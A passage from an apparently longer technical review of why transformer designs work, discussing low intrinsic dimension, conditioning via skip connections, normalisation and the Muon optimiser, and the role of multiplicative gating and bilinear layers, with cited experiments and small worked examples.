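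Networks built this way work, but slightly less well than ordinary ones. The largest in the original experiments had 78 million parameters and classified about 71 per cent of ImageNet test pictures correctly, against about 72 per cent for a standard vision transformer less than a third of its size. *Attention-Only Transformers via Unrolled Subspace Denoising* (2025) removes the feed-forward part. It proves that each layer increases the signal-to-noise ratio for noisy vectors from a mixture of subspaces, and reports results close to those of GPT-2 on language tasks.

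These networks show that compression towards subspaces is enough to motivate a usable layer. They are weaker evidence about ordinary transformers, which have separate query, key and value matrices that could learn to do something other than compression.

### Fine-tuning in a few directions

Fine-tuning means training an existing model further on a new task. In 2020 Aghajanyan, Zettlemoyer and Gupta measured how many numbers this has to change. They left the original parameters $\theta_0$ fixed and set

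$$\theta = \theta_0 + Pz,$$

where $P$ is a fixed random matrix and training adjusts only the short vector $z$. They defined the intrinsic dimension of a task as the smallest length of $z$ that gives 90 per cent of the performance of full fine-tuning. For the language model RoBERTa and a task of recognising paraphrases, 200 numbers were enough.

LoRA, which Hu and colleagues introduced in 2021, turns this into a practical method. It keeps a weight matrix $W$ fixed and adds $BA$, the product of two thin matrices, which are trained. If $W$ is 4,096 by 4,096 and the product has rank 8, training adjusts 65,536 numbers, or 0.4 per cent of the 16.8 million in $W$.

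These results concern changes to a pretrained model. Changing a few directions may be enough to make the model apply an ability it already has, such as comparing sentences, but learning that ability in the first place may have required more. A low-rank change to $W$ also doesn't make $W$ itself, or the vectors it acts on, low-dimensional.

### Does low dimension explain performance?

The interventions on line breaks and release years show that models use some low-dimensional curves. It is harder to show that low dimension is why transformers perform well. Image classifiers without attention have the same rise and fall in intrinsic dimension, so this pattern can't by itself explain transformers' advantage over other networks.

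Better models do not have lower estimated dimensions either. Anderson's estimates stayed between 15 and 25 at both 8 and 70 billion parameters. Havrilla and Liao estimated the dimension of a large text collection from the vectors of models of different sizes, and got 15.6 with a 410-million-parameter model and 20.0 with a model of about 12 billion parameters. Larger models generally predict text better, so if low dimension caused good performance, we might expect the estimate to fall as models grow. The increase is easier to explain if better models pick up more of the real variation in the text.

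Song and Zhong trained a small transformer to add numbers of 5 to 10 digits. Its position vectors lacked the smooth, simple pattern found in language models. It was over 99 per cent accurate on sums like those in its training, but less than 20 per cent accurate on numbers with fewer than five digits. Song and Zhong suspect that the lack of smoothness caused this failure to generalise. Their experiment doesn't establish this, because the model had never seen such short numbers and addition differs from ordinary text in many ways.

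Latent attention and LoRA come closer to a proper test because they limit the number of dimensions instead of measuring it. They show that transformers can do without many of the directions available to them, which supports the geometric account as a claim about how many dimensions transformers need. To support it as an explanation of generalisation, an experiment would have to vary the dimension of the token vectors, hold the training loss fixed, and compare the errors on new text.

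## Do layer designs work because they keep training well conditioned?

Kernel smoothing and low-dimensional geometry describe what a trained layer computes, but they don't explain how gradient descent finds such a layer from random starting parameters. According to the conditioning account, gradient descent succeeds because parts such as skip connections and normalisation keep condition numbers low.

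### The cost of a large condition number

Consider a loss with only two parameters,

$$L(x,y) = \tfrac{1}{2}\left(x^2 + 100y^2\right).$$

The loss $\tfrac{1}{2}(x^2+100y^2)$ has gradient $(x, 100y)$, so a step of size $\eta$ multiplies $x$ by $1-\eta$ and $y$ by $1-100\eta$. If $\eta$ is above 0.02, $y$ grows in magnitude at every step, so the steep direction limits the step size for both parameters. With $\eta = 1/100$, $y$ reaches zero in one step, but $x$ shrinks by only 1 per cent a step and needs about 460 steps to fall to a hundredth of its starting value. With the loss $\tfrac{1}{2}(x^2+y^2)$, a step size of 1 takes both parameters to zero in one step. The matrix of second derivatives has a condition number of 100 for the first loss and 1 for the second.

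In a neural network, the curvature of the loss depends on the Jacobian $J$, here the matrix of derivatives of the outputs with respect to the parameters. When the loss is squared error and the fit is nearly perfect, the matrix of second derivatives is close to $J^{\top}J$. The singular values of $J^{\top}J$ are the squares of those of $J$, so a Jacobian with a condition number of 10 is enough to produce the valley above. The full Jacobian of a language model has one column per parameter, so it is far too large to analyse. Researchers usually study one layer and assume that improving its conditioning helps the whole network.

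### What a skip connection adds

For small changes in its input, a layer acts roughly like a matrix $K$. A skip connection replaces $K$ with $I + K$, where $I$ is the identity matrix. Suppose $K$ is symmetric with eigenvalues 1 and 0.01. Then $I + K$ has eigenvalues 2 and 1.01, and the condition number falls from 100 to about 2.

The benefit of skip connections multiplies with depth. An early layer affects the output only through the later ones, so the Jacobian for its parameters contains a product of matrices. In *Cutting the Skip*, Ji, Martens and colleagues (2025) write out this product, whose factors are $K$ without skip connections and $I + K$ with them. If twelve matrices like the one above all stretch the same direction, their product has a condition number of $10^{24}$ without skips and about 3,600 with them.

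Adding the identity can also worsen conditioning. If $K$ has eigenvalues of 1 and −0.99, its condition number is 1.01, but $I + K$ has singular values of 2 and 0.01 and a condition number of 200, because the layer almost cancels one direction of the residual stream. Heads that subtract an average from each token have such negative eigenvalues, so a setting that keeps tokens distinct may worsen the conditioning. Skip connections also help less when the layer's output is large. Singular values of 100 and 1 become 101 and 2, which only roughly halves the condition number.

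### Why attention needs skip connections most

In *Always Skip Attention* (2025), Ji, Saratchandran and colleagues removed skip connections from small vision transformers, which treat patches of an image as tokens. Removing the skips around the feed-forward layers lowered accuracy on the CIFAR-10 image set by about 2 percentage points, while removing those around attention lowered it by about 22. On the larger Tiny-ImageNet set, the model without attention skips failed to train, as its loss fell slowly and then diverged after 30 passes through the data. The accuracy of ConvMixer, a similar network that mixes patches with learned filters instead of attention, changed by less than 0.2 points without its skips.

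Their explanation starts from attention without the softmax, whose output is $XW_QW_K^{\top}X^{\top}XW_V$. For matrices of full rank and suitable shape, the condition number of a product is at most the product of the condition numbers. The token matrix $X$ appears three times, so

$$\kappa(\text{output}) \le C\,\kappa(X)^3,$$

where $C$ depends only on the weights. A feed-forward layer without its nonlinear step contains $X$ once, so its bound grows only in proportion to $\kappa(X)$. If $\kappa(X) = 100$, the two bounds are $1{,}000{,}000\,C$ for attention and 100 times a similar constant for the feed-forward layer. In a trained model with ordinary softmax attention, the condition number of the attention output was around a million before the skip and around a thousand after it. The feed-forward output stayed near a thousand with or without its skip.

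The theory behind these measurements has gaps. Ji and colleagues take $C$ to be close to 1 because the weights start out random, but a square random matrix of width 192, the width of these models, typically has a condition number in the hundreds. Their result that skips improve conditioning relies on the assumption that a certain product of weights and tokens has no negative eigenvalues, which is the favourable case above and is not guaranteed in a real layer. The proof also compares two upper bounds, and the quantity with the smaller upper bound is not necessarily the smaller quantity. They acknowledge assuming without proof that the worst layer limits the conditioning of the whole network, and that the condition number of a layer's output is a good stand-in for that of its Jacobian.

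Ji and colleagues also changed the conditioning of the input directly, which tests the account more closely than removing skips does. They divided the singular values of each image's token matrix by the largest and raised them to a power $\epsilon$ below 1. With $\epsilon = 0.5$, for example, a value of 0.01 becomes 0.1. On ImageNet, the accuracy of ViT-Base, a standard 12-layer vision transformer, rose from 81.0 to 81.4 per cent at $\epsilon = 0.7$ and stayed there at 0.6. At 0.5 the condition number was lowest but accuracy was back at 81.0, so accuracy did not simply follow the condition number. That setting may have distorted the images too much.

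### Conditioning attention directly

Two co-authors of that work, Hemanth Saratchandran and Simon Lucey of Adelaide University, have developed further methods. Each starts from an upper bound on a condition number and changes the model to lower that bound.

Saratchandran and Lucey (2025), in *Enhancing Transformers Through Conditioned Embedded Tokens*, begin with the output of one head. If $A$ is the matrix of attention weights, then

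$$\kappa(AXW_V) \le \kappa(A)\,\kappa(X)\,\kappa(W_V).$$

One method adds a correction to the token matrix $X$ before the first layer. One version of the correction adds the largest singular value of $X$ to every singular value. The largest then doubles and the smallest becomes at least as large as the old maximum, so the condition number is at most 2. The theory covers only the first layer, but with the correction, measured condition numbers were lower in later layers too.

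Saratchandran and Lucey (2026), in *Spectral Conditioning of Attention Improves Transformer Performance*, turn to the Jacobian with respect to the query, key and value matrices. Their bound is

$$\kappa(J) \le \kappa(X)^3\,\kappa(\Lambda)\,\kappa(W_V)\big(\kappa(W_Q)+\kappa(W_K)\big) + \kappa(X)\,\kappa(A),$$

where $\Lambda$ contains the derivatives of the softmax. To lower it, they add a fixed matrix with 10s on its diagonal to $W_Q$, $W_K$ and $W_V$. If the largest singular value of a weight matrix is 1, all singular values of the corrected matrix lie between 9 and 11, so its condition number is at most 1.22. A year earlier they had advised against correcting queries, keys and values, on the grounds that it could disrupt how attention relates tokens to each other.

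Saratchandran (2026), in *Preconditioned Attention*, uses a general bound from numerical analysis. For a head's output $H$ with singular values $\sigma_1, \dots, \sigma_k$,

$$\kappa(H) \le \frac{2}{\sigma_1\cdots\sigma_k}\left(\frac{\|H\|_F}{\sqrt{k}}\right)^{k},$$

where $\|H\|_F$ is the square root of the sum of the squared entries. Dividing each row of $H$ by its length never increases the right-hand side. In effect, this adds a normalisation step to every head.

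The accuracy of ViT-Base on ImageNet rose by about one percentage point with each method:

| Method | Change to the model | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conditioned embedded tokens | correction added to the token matrix | 80.3% | 81.3% |
| Spectral conditioning | fixed diagonal matrix added to $W_Q$, $W_K$ and $W_V$ | 80.7% | 81.7% |
| Preconditioned attention | each row of a head's output divided by its length | 80.2% | 81.4% |

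The fourth method, from Saratchandran and Lucey's *Conditioned Initialization for Attention* (2026), changes only the starting weights. It sets each value matrix to a rectangular identity matrix and gives each query and key matrix perpendicular columns of equal length, so all three have a condition number of 1 when training begins. The method beat the usual random start in all five vision transformers they tried, and it also beat an existing method that imitates the weights of trained models.

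The gains are consistent. Saratchandran and Lucey trained each model in the spectral conditioning experiments five times, and ViT-Base's gain of 1.0 points is about four times its standard error. A language model with 110 million parameters improved from 78.6 to 79.4 on GLUE, a collection of language-understanding tests. Preconditioned models reached the ordinary models' final accuracy in 20 to 30 per cent fewer passes through the data, which is the kind of benefit the conditioning account predicts. But the unmodified ViT-Base scored from 80.2 to 81.0 per cent across this group's papers, so comparisons between the methods mean little.

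The bounds are a weaker part of the case. The bound on the Jacobian is infinite under the stated definition of the condition number. Adding the same number to every score in a row leaves the softmax unchanged, so $\Lambda$ always has a singular value of zero. If the zero is left out, the rule for products of condition numbers does not always hold. The bound for preconditioned attention is finite but can be very loose. If 32 singular values are 1 and another 32 are 0.5, the condition number is 2 but the bound is about 2,500. Saratchandran and Lucey acknowledge in the paper on initialisation that a tighter bound does not by itself imply a better-conditioned Jacobian. They rely instead on measurements during training, which show lower condition numbers.

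Even those measurements can't show that conditioning caused the gains, because each method also changes something else. Putting 10s on the diagonals of $W_Q$ and $W_K$ gives the product $W_QW_K^{\top}$ a term of 100 times the identity on the corrected entries. Each token's query and key become longer and more alike, so at the start of training tokens attend mostly to themselves, with a much narrower bandwidth. Dividing a head's output by its length means the head can no longer add almost nothing to a token, as ordinary heads do with attention sinks. A convincing test would compare two changes that have the same effect on the weights' scale and on attention, only one of which improves the condition number.

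### Normalisation as control of singular values

Normalisation improves conditioning when the poor conditioning comes from token vectors of unequal length. Two perpendicular token vectors with lengths 100 and 1 form a matrix with a condition number of 100. RMSNorm gives them the same length, which lowers the condition number to 1. It does not fix poor conditioning caused by vectors that point in similar directions. Two vectors of length 1 with a cosine similarity of 0.98 form a matrix with singular values $\sqrt{1.98}$ and $\sqrt{0.02}$, so the condition number is about 10 both before and after normalisation.

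Normalisation also keeps the scale of the numbers steady over many layers. Ji, Sabanayagam and colleagues (2026), in *The Quantization Benefits of Residual-Free Transformers*, analyse an idealised network without it. Each layer multiplies the variance of the entries by a factor $c$ without skips and by $1 + c$ with them. With $c = 0.5$, 24 layers shrink the variance by a factor of about 17 million without skips and enlarge it by a factor of about 17,000 with them. Normalising the input to each layer keeps the scale of that input steady in either case. Skips alone therefore prevent the shrinkage but cause growth, which may be why nearly all transformers combine them with normalisation.

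Query–key normalisation limits the attention scores by rescaling every query and key to a fixed length before taking dot products. If each vector has 64 entries of typical size 1, that length is 8, and the scores after division by $\sqrt{64}$ stay between −8 and 8, ignoring any learned scale. They stay within this range even if the singular values of $W_Q$ and $W_K$ grow during training.

Such a limit guards against the vanishing gradients that the division by $\sqrt{d_k}$ was also meant to prevent. With two keys that receive weights $p$ and $1-p$, the only nonzero singular value of the softmax derivative is $2p(1-p)$, which is 0.5 when the weights are equal and about 0.002 when $p = 0.999$. When attention is very flat, all rows of the attention matrix $A$ are nearly uniform, so $A$ is close to rank 1, and *Cutting the Skip* shows that its condition number becomes very large. $A$ is best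 conditioned when each token attends only to itself, but the softmax derivative almost vanishes there, so any choice of temperature is a compromise between the two.

### Muon and rare facts

An optimiser can also even out the steps that gradient descent takes. Adam, the standard optimiser for transformers, rescales each entry of the gradient separately. Muon, which Jordan and colleagues introduced in 2024, treats the gradient of a weight matrix as a whole. One Muon step works as follows:

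1. Compute the gradient of the loss with respect to the weight matrix.
2. Combine it with a running average of earlier gradients, to get a matrix $M$.
3. Divide $M$ by $\|M\|_F$, so that no singular value exceeds 1.
4. Apply a polynomial to $M$ several times, to bring its singular values close to 1.
5. Multiply the result by the learning rate and subtract it from the weights.

If $M = USV^{\top}$, where $S$ contains the singular values and $U$ and $V$ the directions they belong to, the ideal result of the fourth step is $UV^{\top}$. The weights then move equally far in all the directions of the gradient. Computing $U$ and $V$ exactly would be slow, so Muon uses only matrix multiplications. Zhang and Martens (2026), in *Orthogonal Self-Attention*, give the classical version of this method, called the Newton–Schulz iteration:

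$$M \leftarrow \tfrac{1}{2}M\left(3I - M^{\top}M\right).$$

Since $M^{\top}M = VS^2V^{\top}$, this leaves the directions unchanged and turns each singular value $\sigma$ into $\tfrac{1}{2}\sigma(3-\sigma^2)$. If the singular values are 10 and 1, dividing by $\|M\|_F \approx 10.05$ makes them 0.995 and 0.0995. After five rounds they are 1.00 and 0.66, and after eight they are 1.000 and 0.998. Muon uses a related polynomial, usually for five rounds, that raises small values faster but brings the singular values only roughly to 1.

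Muon trains language models faster than Adam, and one explanation is that it helps them learn rare facts. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Muon Outperforms Adam in Tail-End Associative Memory Learning*, varied which weight matrices Muon trained. Most of the gain came from the value and output matrices of attention and from the feed-forward layers, which they regard as the parts that store associations. Text contains a few very common associations and many rare ones. Models trained with Muon learned the rare ones better than models trained with Adam, and the singular values of their weight matrices were more even.

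A simple memory shows why this might happen. Suppose a matrix stores facts as a sum of products $v_ik_i^{\top}$, each linking a key to a value, where the keys are perpendicular to each other and so are the values. Early in training, each fact contributes to the gradient in proportion to its frequency, so the gradient's singular values are roughly proportional to these frequencies. A gradient descent step therefore strengthens a fact that occurs in one of every 10 examples about 1,000 times as much as a fact that occurs in one of every 10,000, while Muon strengthens both equally. *Muon in Associative Memory Learning* proves that, in a linear memory, ordinary gradient descent learns common and rare associations at very different rates, while Muon progresses much more evenly. Real models may store more facts than they have dimensions, so that the keys overlap and a singular direction no longer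 corresponds to one fact. *Sharp Capacity Scaling of Spectral Optimizers in Learning Associative Memory* extends the theory to that case.

The proof compares Muon with plain gradient descent, but the experiments compare it with Adam, which already corrects some imbalances. The theory therefore explains the direction of the difference better than its size. It also identifies a source of poor conditioning outside the network: how often facts occur in the training text. Skip connections and normalisation layers cannot change this, so layer design can be only part of what makes transformers trainable.

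### Training without normalisation or skips

If normalisation and skips are there for conditioning, it matters whether a transformer can train without them. In 2025 Zhu and colleagues replaced every normalisation layer with Dynamic Tanh, which computes

$$\gamma\tanh(\alpha x) + \beta$$

for each entry $x$ separately, with learned $\alpha$, $\beta$ and $\gamma$. Transformers for images and language performed about as well as before. Later work obtained better results with a different S-shaped curve, the error function. These functions never measure a vector's length, so transformers don't need a layer that makes all lengths equal. A defender of the conditioning account can reply that the curves still cap extreme entries and so limit the largest singular values. That is plausible, but it shifts the explanation from equal lengths to limited extremes, and supporting it would take measurements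 of the condition number with both kinds of layer.

Removing skip connections is harder. *Deep Transformers without Shortcuts* (2023) reports that a standard transformer without them was untrainable, with its loss stuck at around 7.5. With a modified form of attention, the model could be trained, but it needed about five times as many steps as an ordinary transformer. *Simplifying Transformer Blocks* (2023) identifies the main idea behind such modifications as starting with attention matrices close to the identity, so that each token attends mostly to itself.

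*Cutting the Skip* obtains a similar start without changing the architecture. Ji and colleagues choose the initial weights so that

$$W_QW_K^{\top} = \alpha Z + \beta I,$$

where $Z$ is a random matrix, and so that $W_VW_O$ stretches all directions equally. They tested this start with AdamW, a common variant of Adam, and with SOAP, an optimiser that uses information about how gradient entries vary together. ViT-Base reached the following accuracies on ImageNet:

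| Model | AdamW | SOAP |
|---|---|---|
| with skips | 80.3% | 80.1% |
| without skips, usual start | 61.4% | 77.0% |
| without skips, conditioned start | 78.1% | 80.8% |

The best evidence for the conditioning account comes from transformers without skip connections. Removing the skips did great damage. Two measures meant to improve conditioning each repaired some of it, and together they repaired all of it. Defenders of the account can therefore argue that layers need good conditioning, and that skips are only the easiest way to get it.

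The experiment does not separate the effects of poor conditioning from those of blurring, because a start close to the identity also protects the tokens from rank collapse. The two problems overlap, since a matrix of rank 1 has an infinite condition number. In a sense, the conditioned start also moves the skip connection into the attention weights, where training can later change it. Ji and colleagues concede that their assumption about the worst layer "does not hold universally" and that they did not check the conditions under which it should hold.

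Their results also bear on whether skips do anything besides help training. Among models trained without labels, those without skips were much better at finding the main object in a picture. On one data set, the model without skips scored 53.5, compared with 32.3 for the model with skips. They argue that skips keep reintroducing early features into later layers, which interferes with more abstract ones. On images of complex scenes, however, the model without skips did slightly worse when the test used the features of a single layer.

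Removing the skips from language models still lowers accuracy and complicates training. Ji, Sabanayagam and colleagues trained 24-layer models and tested them on eight sets of commonsense questions. When both models used the KL Shampoo optimiser, average accuracy was 0.435 without skips and 0.452 with them. The skipless model also needed a special initialisation and an attention temperature that changed with depth. It completed 1.70 training steps per second, against 4.77 for an ordinary model trained with AdamW. Training it with Muon raised the speed to 4.60 steps per second but ended with a higher loss.

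The skipless language model did have one clear advantage, which is that its numbers were easier to round. Skips preserve unusually large entries, while a layer without them mixes all entries and so evens them out. When Ji and colleagues stored the weights with 8 bits and the activations (the numbers passed between layers) with 6, the accuracy of the model with skips fell to 0.348, while the skipless model's was 0.414.

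Zhang and Martens go furthest, removing both skips and normalisation. They replace softmax attention with

$$A = \exp(S), \qquad S = \frac{\alpha}{\sqrt{d_v}}\left(QK^{\top} - KQ^{\top}\right),$$

where $d_v$ is the width of a head and $\exp$ is the matrix exponential. Swapping rows and columns reverses the sign of $S$, which guarantees that $A$ is orthogonal, so all its singular values are 1. It can't make tokens collapse together. It can also have negative entries, so a head of this kind is not a kernel smoother. On MNIST, an easy set of handwritten digits, the model matched an ordinary vision transformer on new images and came close to its training speed.

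This design does not work in ordinary language models. A causal mask makes the attention matrix triangular, and the only triangular orthogonal matrices are diagonal. A diagonal attention matrix passes no information between tokens, so a decoder-only model cannot mix tokens without some ill-conditioning in its attention matrices.

### Why good conditioning is not enough

Good conditioning makes a network easier to train, but it doesn't ensure that the trained network is useful. For example, a stack of orthogonal matrices has a condition number of 1 at any depth, but it can only rotate or reflect its input. Good conditioning also doesn't directly explain why a network predicts well on new data. Most experiments with conditioned attention report accuracy on new images, which doesn't separate the effect of faster training from any change in generalisation. The conditioning explanation of gated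 layers likewise concerns only faster training.

The comparison with ConvMixer suggests that good conditioning is not the main reason attention works. ConvMixer hardly needed its skips, while attention failed without them. Designers still choose attention and add skips and normalisation to make training manageable, so it must have some other advantage. The bound for attention contains a cube because attention multiplies three quantities computed from the same tokens. This multiplication makes attention hard to train, but it may also be what makes it useful.

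## What does multiplying features together add?

According to the multiplicative account, products of features are worth the trouble they cause in training because they save parameters.

Jayakumar, Czarnecki and colleagues (2020), in *Multiplicative Interactions and Where to Find Them*, define a multiplicative interaction between two vectors $x$ and $z$. Its $k$-th output is

$$f_k(x,z) = \sum_{i,j} W_{ijk}\,z_i x_j + \sum_i U_{ik}\,z_i + \sum_j V_{jk}\,x_j + b_k,$$

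where training sets $W$, $U$, $V$ and $b$. An ordinary layer has only the last three terms, so a change in $x$ has the same effect whatever $z$ is. The first term lets $z$ alter the matrix that multiplies $x$. The two vectors can also be the same one.

The full array $W$ is too big for most purposes. If $x$, $z$ and the output each have 1,024 numbers, $W$ has about 1.07 billion entries, roughly three times the example model's 360 million parameters. Practical layers therefore restrict $W$. Gating, for instance, lets each number computed from $z$ scale only one number computed from $x$.

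Jayakumar and colleagues proved that replacing the ordinary layers of a ReLU network with multiplicative ones strictly enlarges the set of functions it can compute exactly. For example, one product computes $x^2$, but a ReLU network can only approximate it because the network's output is made of straight pieces. They add that this result means little by itself, since an exotic activation function would also enlarge the set. Its importance depends on whether the new functions are useful and how efficiently a network can compute them.

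### The product of two inputs

Suppose a network has to output $x_1x_2$, where each input is 1 or −1. The output is 1 if the inputs agree and −1 if they differ. No sum $a(x_1) + b(x_2)$ can do this, for any functions $a$ and $b$. The sum's outputs for $(1,1)$ and $(-1,-1)$ add up to $a(1)+a(-1)+b(1)+b(-1)$, and so do its outputs for $(1,-1)$ and $(-1,1)$. But the product requires the first pair to add up to 2 and the second to add up to −2.

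One multiplication solves the problem, but so do two ReLU units:

$$\max(0,\,x_1+x_2) + \max(0,\,-x_1-x_2) - 1 = |x_1+x_2| - 1.$$

An ordinary feed-forward layer can combine features because it adds its inputs before the nonlinear step. On inputs of this kind, it needs only one more unit than a layer that multiplies features together.

The difference grows when the inputs can take any value. A ReLU network can use the identity

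$$x_1x_2 = \tfrac{1}{4}(x_1+x_2)^2 - \tfrac{1}{4}(x_1-x_2)^2$$

and approximate each square by straight pieces. For inputs between −1 and 1, ten pieces per square keep the error within 0.01, which takes about 20 units. Keeping it within 0.0001 takes about 200. The error falls with the square of the number of units, the same rate that Queiruga derives for plain networks, while a product has no error at all. On real-valued inputs, then, the benefit of multiplying is economy.

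Jayakumar and colleagues tried to measure how many parameters multiplication saves by training small networks to compute dot products and gates. The number of parameters needed seemed to grow exponentially with the length of the vectors for a plain network, but only quadratically for a multiplicative one. The plain network was better at adding two vectors. The exponential growth can't be a limit on what plain networks can express, because applying the construction above to each pair of corresponding entries gives a dot product with a number of parameters that grows only slightly faster than the square of the length. More likely, 6,000 training steps were too few to find such a solution, so the experiment measures how easily the networks can be trained as well as what they can express.

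### Where a transformer multiplies

In a transformer layer, attention scores multiply features of one token by features of another, attention weights multiply values, and gated feed-forward layers multiply two projections of the same token's vector.

The multiplicative account is best read as a claim about products of different projections, since under a broader definition plain networks multiply too. ReLU multiplies its input by 1 or 0, and Swish multiplies it by a number between 0 and 1. *Rethinking Neural Nonlinearity as Gating* (2026) therefore argues that every standard activation function is already a gate. Under that definition, multiplication can't explain why gated layers do better than plain ones. The two still differ in that a gated unit combines two directions of its input, while a ReLU unit responds to only one because both of its factors come from the same projection.

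### Attention scores as sums over pairs of features

Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, use the product in attention to explain why a head attends to a particular token. They first approximate each token's vector as a sum of features, which are directions that tend to have a recognisable meaning. A separate network, called a sparse autoencoder, finds these directions. Write the vector of the querying token as $\sum_i a_i f_i$ and that of the other token as $\sum_j b_j g_j$, where $f_i$ and $g_j$ are features and $a_i$ and $b_j$ their strengths. Before scaling, the attention score is

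$$\sum_{i,j} a_i b_j\,\big(f_i W_Q W_K^{\top} g_j^{\top}\big),$$

plus terms for constants and for the part that the features miss. Each term in the sum needs both of its features to be present. Sorting the terms by size shows which pairs drive the score. Kamath and colleagues, who work at Anthropic, call this method QK attribution.

In one example, they asked Claude 3.5 Haiku whether a banana is yellow. Some attention heads, called "concordance heads", attended from the colour to the banana when the two matched, and others, called "discordance heads", did so when they clashed. Yellow on the query side and banana on the key side raised the score in the concordance heads and lowered it in the discordance heads, while red and banana did the reverse. There was no clear evidence of the method they had expected, in which the model works out the colour of a banana and then compares it with the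 stated colour.

This is close to the problem of the two inputs. If the question could also be about a strawberry, a concordance head would need to give high scores to yellow with banana and red with strawberry, and low scores to the other two pairs. Multiplying a number for the colour by a number for the fruit can produce that pattern, but adding two such numbers can't.

To test whether the heads drive the answer, Kamath and colleagues strengthened a "red" feature and weakened a "yellow" one in the queries of these heads only. The answer changed from yes to no. The same heads also seemed to check sums. For $18+5=23$, the important pair was a feature for numbers five apart and one for the number 5.

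The method explains attention scores better than attention weights. Softmax makes a token's weight depend on the other tokens' scores as well as its own, and finding which of those tokens matter still takes manual inspection. The evidence is also limited to a few selected prompts in one model.

### Gated feed-forward layers since 2020

Dauphin and colleagues introduced gated linear units in 2016, in networks without attention. Their gate was the sigmoid function $1/(1+e^{-z})$, which lies between 0 and 1. Shazeer put this gate and several others into a transformer. The full results of his parameter-matched comparison, in the logarithm of perplexity on new text, were:

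| Feed-forward layer | What multiplies the second projection | Log perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| ReLU | nothing | 1.677 |
| GELU | nothing | 1.679 |
| Swish | nothing | 1.683 |
| GLU | sigmoid of the first projection | 1.663 |
| Bilinear | the first projection itself | 1.648 |
| ReGLU | ReLU of the first projection | 1.645 |
| SwiGLU | Swish of the first projection | 1.636 |
| GEGLU | GELU of the first projection | 1.633 |

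GELU is another smooth relative of ReLU. Replacing ReLU with GELU or Swish did not help, but every layer that multiplied two projections outperformed every layer that did not. After further training on specific tasks, the results were noisier, but gated layers still did better in most comparisons.

Llama and Qwen now use SwiGLU, and Google's Gemma uses GEGLU. Gerstner and Schütze (2025), in *Understanding Gated Neurons in Transformers from Their Input-Output Functionality*, examined the weights of 12 such models. Each hidden unit has a gate vector, an input vector and an output vector. The unit compares the gate and input vectors with the token's vector, multiplies the two results, and adds the output vector to the residual stream in proportion to that product.

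They give a made-up example in which the gate vector detects that a verb should come next, and the input and output vectors both stand for the word "review". If a verb is likely, the unit strengthens any existing evidence for or against "review". If not, it does almost nothing. Units that strengthen the direction they detect were common in the early and middle layers of all 12 models, while later layers had more units that weaken it.

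Many units also had gate and input vectors that were nearly perpendicular but seemed to represent the same concept. Gerstner and Schütze call this double checking, because the unit responds strongly only if both vectors detect the concept. A plain unit can't do this because it has only one input vector. These findings come mostly from the geometry of the weights, so they are better evidence of what the units are set up to do than of how much each contributes to the predictions.

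### Layers with products and no activation function

The bilinear layer in Shazeer's comparison has no activation function at all. It computes

$$\big(xW_{\text{gate}} \odot xW_{\text{up}}\big)\,W_{\text{down}},$$

and still achieved about 70 per cent of SwiGLU's improvement over ReLU. The product itself makes the layer nonlinear, since doubling the input quadruples the output.

Bilinear layers are easier to analyse than other feed-forward layers. Each output is a weighted sum of products $x_ix_j$, so a symmetric matrix $B$ describes it completely. Splitting $B$ into eigenvectors $u_r$ with eigenvalues $\lambda_r$ gives

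$$xBx^{\top} = \sum_r \lambda_r\,(x\cdot u_r)^2.$$

For the product $x_1x_2$, the eigenvalues are $\tfrac12$ and $-\tfrac12$, and the eigenvectors point along $(1,1)$ and $(1,-1)$, which recovers the identity with two squares. Pearce, Dooms and colleagues (2024), in *Bilinear MLPs enable weight-based mechanistic interpretability*, applied this decomposition to image classifiers and language models. They found that a few eigenvectors often capture most of what an output responds to, and that many of these are clearly interpretable. They found this from the weights, without running the model on data.

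Bilinear layers work well without an activation function, but they are still nonlinear because they multiply features together. A plain layer without its activation function would collapse into a single matrix. The success of bilinear layers shows that the product can replace the activation function, not that a feed-forward layer can do without nonlinearity. So *Half the Nonlinearity Is Wasted* (2026) is wrong to cite the small loss from removing the activation function as support for its claim that most feed-forward computation is close to linear.

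### Which part of the gate matters?

Two experiments from 2026 changed only the gate. Ge, Yang and Nie (2026), in *Is SwiGLU's Open Positive Tail Necessary*, replaced Swish, which grows without limit for large inputs, with a function that peaks at an input of about 0.88 and then falls back to zero. Averaged over three runs, the loss on new text was 0.11 per cent lower than SwiGLU's in models with 9 million parameters and 0.12 per cent higher in models with 30 million.

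When they instead removed the large positive values from already trained SwiGLU models, the loss rose by 0.40 in the smaller models and 0.96 in the larger ones. The models had only come to depend on the gate they were trained with, although this test alone would have suggested that a gate has to be open for large inputs.

Zhang (2026), in *TriPLU*, varied the number of projections that a layer multiplies. The models had about 282,000 parameters and predicted children's stories character by character:

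| Feed-forward layer | Validation loss |
|---|---|
| SwiGLU | 1.1017 |
| product of two projections | 1.1026 |
| product of three projections | 1.0637 |
| product of four projections | 1.0780 |

The plain product of two projections performed nearly as well as SwiGLU, which again suggests that the activation function contributes little. Adding a third factor helped, but not in every test. In models with 7 million parameters, the three-way product did better than SwiGLU at a low learning rate but worse in shorter runs at higher rates. It also did worse on pairs of neighbouring tokens that had never occurred in training, so some of its advantage may come from learning particular combinations of tokens, which doesn't help with new ones.

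Gates might also help for a reason that has little to do with combining features. *Learning Less Is More* (2026) points out that gating shrinks a feed-forward layer's output at the start of training, and argues that this keeps attention in the upper layers from specialising before the lower layers have learned useful features. If a gated layer is two-thirds as wide as a plain one and otherwise has the same activation function and output weights, its average squared output is $2\nu/3$ times that of the plain layer, where $\nu$ is the variance of each projection. With 1,024 numbers per token and starting weights of typical size 0.02, $\nu$ is about 0.41, which makes the output about half as long. Multiplying a plain layer's output by a constant would have the same initial effect, which offers a simple test of this explanation.

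### The condition-number explanation

Lyu and colleagues argue that gating helps mainly by improving the conditioning of training. They compare two networks with one hidden layer:

$$\sum_k v_k \max(0,\,w_k\cdot x) \qquad\text{and}\qquad \sum_k v_k\,(p_k\cdot x)\max(0,\,w_k\cdot x).$$

All the weights start at random. The hidden layer is so wide that each weight barely moves during training, an idealisation called the neural tangent kernel regime. The speed of training then depends on a fixed matrix $K$. Its entry $K_{ij}$ is the dot product of the network's gradients on examples $i$ and $j$, and measures how much fitting one example changes the network's output on the other.

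The effect of the gate on $K$ follows in four steps:

1. In the plain network, the derivative with respect to $v_k$ is $\max(0, w_k\cdot x)$. Each hidden unit therefore contributes the product of this quantity for example $i$ and for example $j$.
2. In the gated network, the derivative has the extra factor $p_k\cdot x$, so the contribution gains the factor $(p_k\cdot x_i)(p_k\cdot x_j)$.
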